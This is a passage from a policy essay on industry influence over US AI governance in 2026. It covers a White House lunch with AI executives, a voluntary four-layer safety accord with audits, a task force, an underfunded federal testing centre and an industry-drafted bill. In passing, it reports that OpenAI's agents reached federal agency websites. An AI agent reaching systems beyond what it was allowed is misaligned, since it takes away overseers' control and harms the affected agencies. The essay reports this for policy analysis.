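Ordinary citizens have no bloc of seats in either. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, wants to put community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". It published a white paper in July, followed by recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September its organisers were still designing a toolkit for running the assemblies. Even if the UN accepts the idea, citizens would be advising a forum that has only an advisory role.

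### Lunch at the White House

By late September 2026, members of Congress from both parties wanted stronger oversight of AI. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had reached the websites of three federal agencies, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of a model that had failed internal safety tests (NDTV, *Trump To Host OpenAI, Google, Meta Chiefs At White House*). The next day, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the industry's leaders over lunch.

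Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, obtained a list of 31 people who had accepted. Besides Trump and Johnson, it named ten officials, including Vice President JD Vance, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The other 19 came from industry and investment:

- **AI developers and large technology companies:** Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Elon Musk.
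- **Chipmakers:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Hock Tan of Broadcom and Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron.
- **Other software companies:** Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and the heads of Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow and Exiger.
- **Investors:** Brad Gerstner, Chamath Palihapitiya and David Sacks, who had earlier been Trump's AI adviser.

Sources disagree about the final number of guests. The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear* reports room for 34 including Trump, while 聯合新聞網's *誰最靠近川普 一張座位表看AI巨頭權力排序* counts 34 guests besides him. At least one guest, Tom Brown of Anthropic, seems to have been added late. He was on Trump's seating plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai next to Musk, Nadella next to Bezos*, but not on the earlier list. By that earlier list, about three in five of those at the table came from industry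 and investment. The list included no independent specialists and nobody representing a union, a consumer group or a town with a data centre. The three elected politicians were all Republicans.

Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump, with Pichai beside Musk. Nadella and Bezos sat across the table near Vance. Amodei sat near one end, between other technology executives. Some journalists thought the seating reflected attitudes to regulation, with opponents of regulation closest to the president. That fits Huang and Amodei but not Musk, who had recently begun to favour more government oversight. Amodei had a private dinner with Trump two days earlier, which probably mattered more than where he sat at lunch.

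Sam Altman missed the lunch because OpenAI was holding its annual conference in San Francisco. Apple wasn't there either, and *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法* (汤, 2026) reports that the company was not invited.

### What the companies promised

After nearly two hours, Trump announced an accord that he, Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk had signed. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended but are not among the signatories.

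The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. It sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas to watch include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
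3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator make its own assessment.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the safety teams and receiving the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), the document has no legal weight and uses the word "should" for the four layers. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories said it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

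AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. But audits were a real change for the administration. Its officials had distrusted the evaluation groups because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down, and Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience".

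None of the four layers requires a company to stop at a given level of danger or to publish what the auditor finds, so a lot depends on the choice of auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious fault and each outside evaluator has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company has to publish the first evaluation, the fault is missed 20% of the time. If it can hire up to five evaluators, one after another, and publish only a favourable result, its chance of getting one rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even if nobody lies or runs a bad test.

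Trump said executives at the lunch also promised to do more for people who live near data centres, by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Those people weren't at the lunch, and might have asked for something else, such as the right to refuse a data centre.

### The task force and the science council

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and the outside participants include Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials said the force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks.

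The force's remit is broader than its membership suggests. Trump said it would handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its charter proposes considering a legal requirement for laboratories to report hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards, which would go further than the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, who is working on the FRONTIER Act, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

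The force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report is due 120 days later. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks, including whether people can keep control of models. Trump had announced the council's first members in March. Most of them run or invest in technology companies, including Huang, Zuckerberg and Su. Two of the six companies that signed the accord have their chief executives on the council that will assess AI's risks for the government.

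The task force had no assigned role in carrying out the accord in early October, but it later took one on. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the officials and signers met on 3 December and set dates. The companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but there is still no penalty for breaking them.

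### The government's own testers

The accord would matter less if the government could test models thoroughly itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence", is responsible for that testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

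AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, describes an agency poorly equipped for its work. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

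Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's ties to the White House had recently become closer and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. AP didn't report that anyone had altered a finding, but the centre no longer publishes its results, so outsiders would have trouble telling if someone did.

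OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It doesn't seem to have wanted a weak regulator, though it might also have preferred one federal tester to many different state rules.

### How capture works

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence in the United States. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine information management. These counts reflect the concerns of a small group of experts and don't measure how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

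Companies' information gives them influence because officials who can't examine a system have to ask its maker. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave AP the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Finding the mistake requires a record of every step, and for an unreleased model the developer decides who sees that record. Developers can also limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them at all.

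Being invited to a forum doesn't guarantee a say in its agenda. In November 2023 the US government held a workshop to plan an AI testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) describes asking at the workshop for every working group to address problems such as discrimination. Officials didn't take up the suggestion, and the group on society and technology became one on safety and security. The institute's consortium of more than 200 organisations later included unions and non-profits, but the subjects they cared most about were no longer on the agenda. This is one participant's account, and specialists in catastrophic risk may have welcomed the change as much as companies did.

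Companies can also secure a favourable setting by sponsoring events. On the day of the lunch, the administration launched a chatbot for government services, and the programme listed Google, SpaceX and Meta among the event's sponsors, according to Daily Sabah.

Moves between industry and government create influence because people take their contacts and habits of thought with them, and may hope to move back. At the start of Trump's second term, his two main AI advisers, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. But banning such moves would stop governments from hiring former employees of AI developers, who could help them find out what a developer might be hiding. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety, as FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reports. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making models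 do what people intend, and had then founded a non-profit research centre.

Developers reply that only they know the systems. They have a point, because officials who have never trained a model may demand a useless test. Clayton made a similar case by pointing to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. But finance is also a warning, because bank regulators found that different banks' models gave very different estimates of the same risks, and after the 2008 crisis they limited how far banks could rely on these models.

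Car makers, like AI developers, know their products better than officials do, but the US government still crash-tests cars itself and publishes the results. Officials lack some of what developers know about AI because the government has chosen not to pay to find it out. A testing centre with $10 million a year will depend on companies, however honest its staff are.

### A bill written by a developer

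Companies have the most direct influence when they draft legislation themselves. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would be overridden.

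Much can depend on how a single word, such as "imminent", is used in drafting. Testers might find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but see no sign that anyone is trying to. A court might then call the danger catastrophic but not imminent, and the model would stay on sale. A legislator without technical staff could easily miss this and read the clause as a strong power to stop dangerous models.

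In the bill's favour, it would have given the government a legal power that the accord does not, at a time when Trump had ruled out federal regulation. Campaigners also draft bills, and Congress can change or ignore any draft it receives. The draft is therefore evidence of an attempt to influence the law rather than evidence of capture.

After publication drew objections, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This seems to fit Culpepper's rule that business loses power when people are watching, although the people watching closely enough to object to a clause were mostly specialists.

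### Whether members explain the results

Forums with many executives have tended to produce voluntary promises. The executives may not be the cause, because governments that want voluntary promises also tend to invite executives.

An invented example shows how this pattern can mislead. Suppose 50 governments want light rules and 50 want strict ones. Of those that want light rules, 80% hold a forum dominated by industry and the rest hold a mixed one. Of those that want strict rules, 20% hold an industry forum and the rest a mixed one. Whoever attends, 90% of the first group and 30% of the second end up with voluntary measures. Voluntary measures would then follow 78% of the industry forums (39 of 50) and 42% of the mixed ones (21 of 50). Membership would look very important, although it has no effect in this example.

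The White House lunch fits this explanation well. The day before, Johnson said "We do not need a moratorium" and warned against heavy regulation. On the morning of the lunch, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI's development. Both men already opposed strict rules, so the guests can't have persuaded them at the lunch, though some guests had been advising Trump for a long time.

President Biden's record suggests that such meetings also end in promises because a president has limited power to impose rules on AI companies without a new law from Congress, and only the companies can promise to restrain themselves. In May 2023 he met the heads of four AI companies, and in June he met researchers and other experts in San Francisco, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).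 In July he announced commitments from seven companies, and others joined later. These commitments were voluntary, even though Biden was much more willing to regulate than Trump and had listened to a wider range of people. After Trump's election in 2024, only some of the 16 signatories that FedScoop contacted said explicitly that they would keep to the commitments, according to *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

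The new government also changed the testing centre, though the centre's main tasks stayed much the same. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and said regulation would no longer limit innovators, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Companies had wanted less regulation for years, but the change came when voters elected a president who agreed with them.

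Members seem to have more influence over the details. On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and 17 days later the accord included outside audits. Trump's officials had shown little sign of wanting audits before, so the idea probably came from the industry. If a union leader had taken part, the accord might have mentioned jobs, and an independent evaluator might have asked for a rule against replacing auditors who report unfavorable findings.

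Public concern may have had more influence than either. In mid-September Trump was calling the fear of extinction a hoax, but by the end of the month he had endorsed safety audits, with much the same executives around him throughout. Meanwhile, OpenAI had reported more incidents with its agents. An election was also approaching, and more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. The incidents and the polls came too close together to separate their effects, and neither led to a binding rule.

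A government could test how membership affects a panel's recommendations by giving the same question, evidence and legal powers to two panels, one made up mostly of developers and the other of independent specialists and citizens. If their recommendations differed, membership would be the most likely reason. Running several panels of each kind would be better, since two panels could differ by chance. No government has tried this with AI, and a government that already wants a particular recommendation has little reason to.
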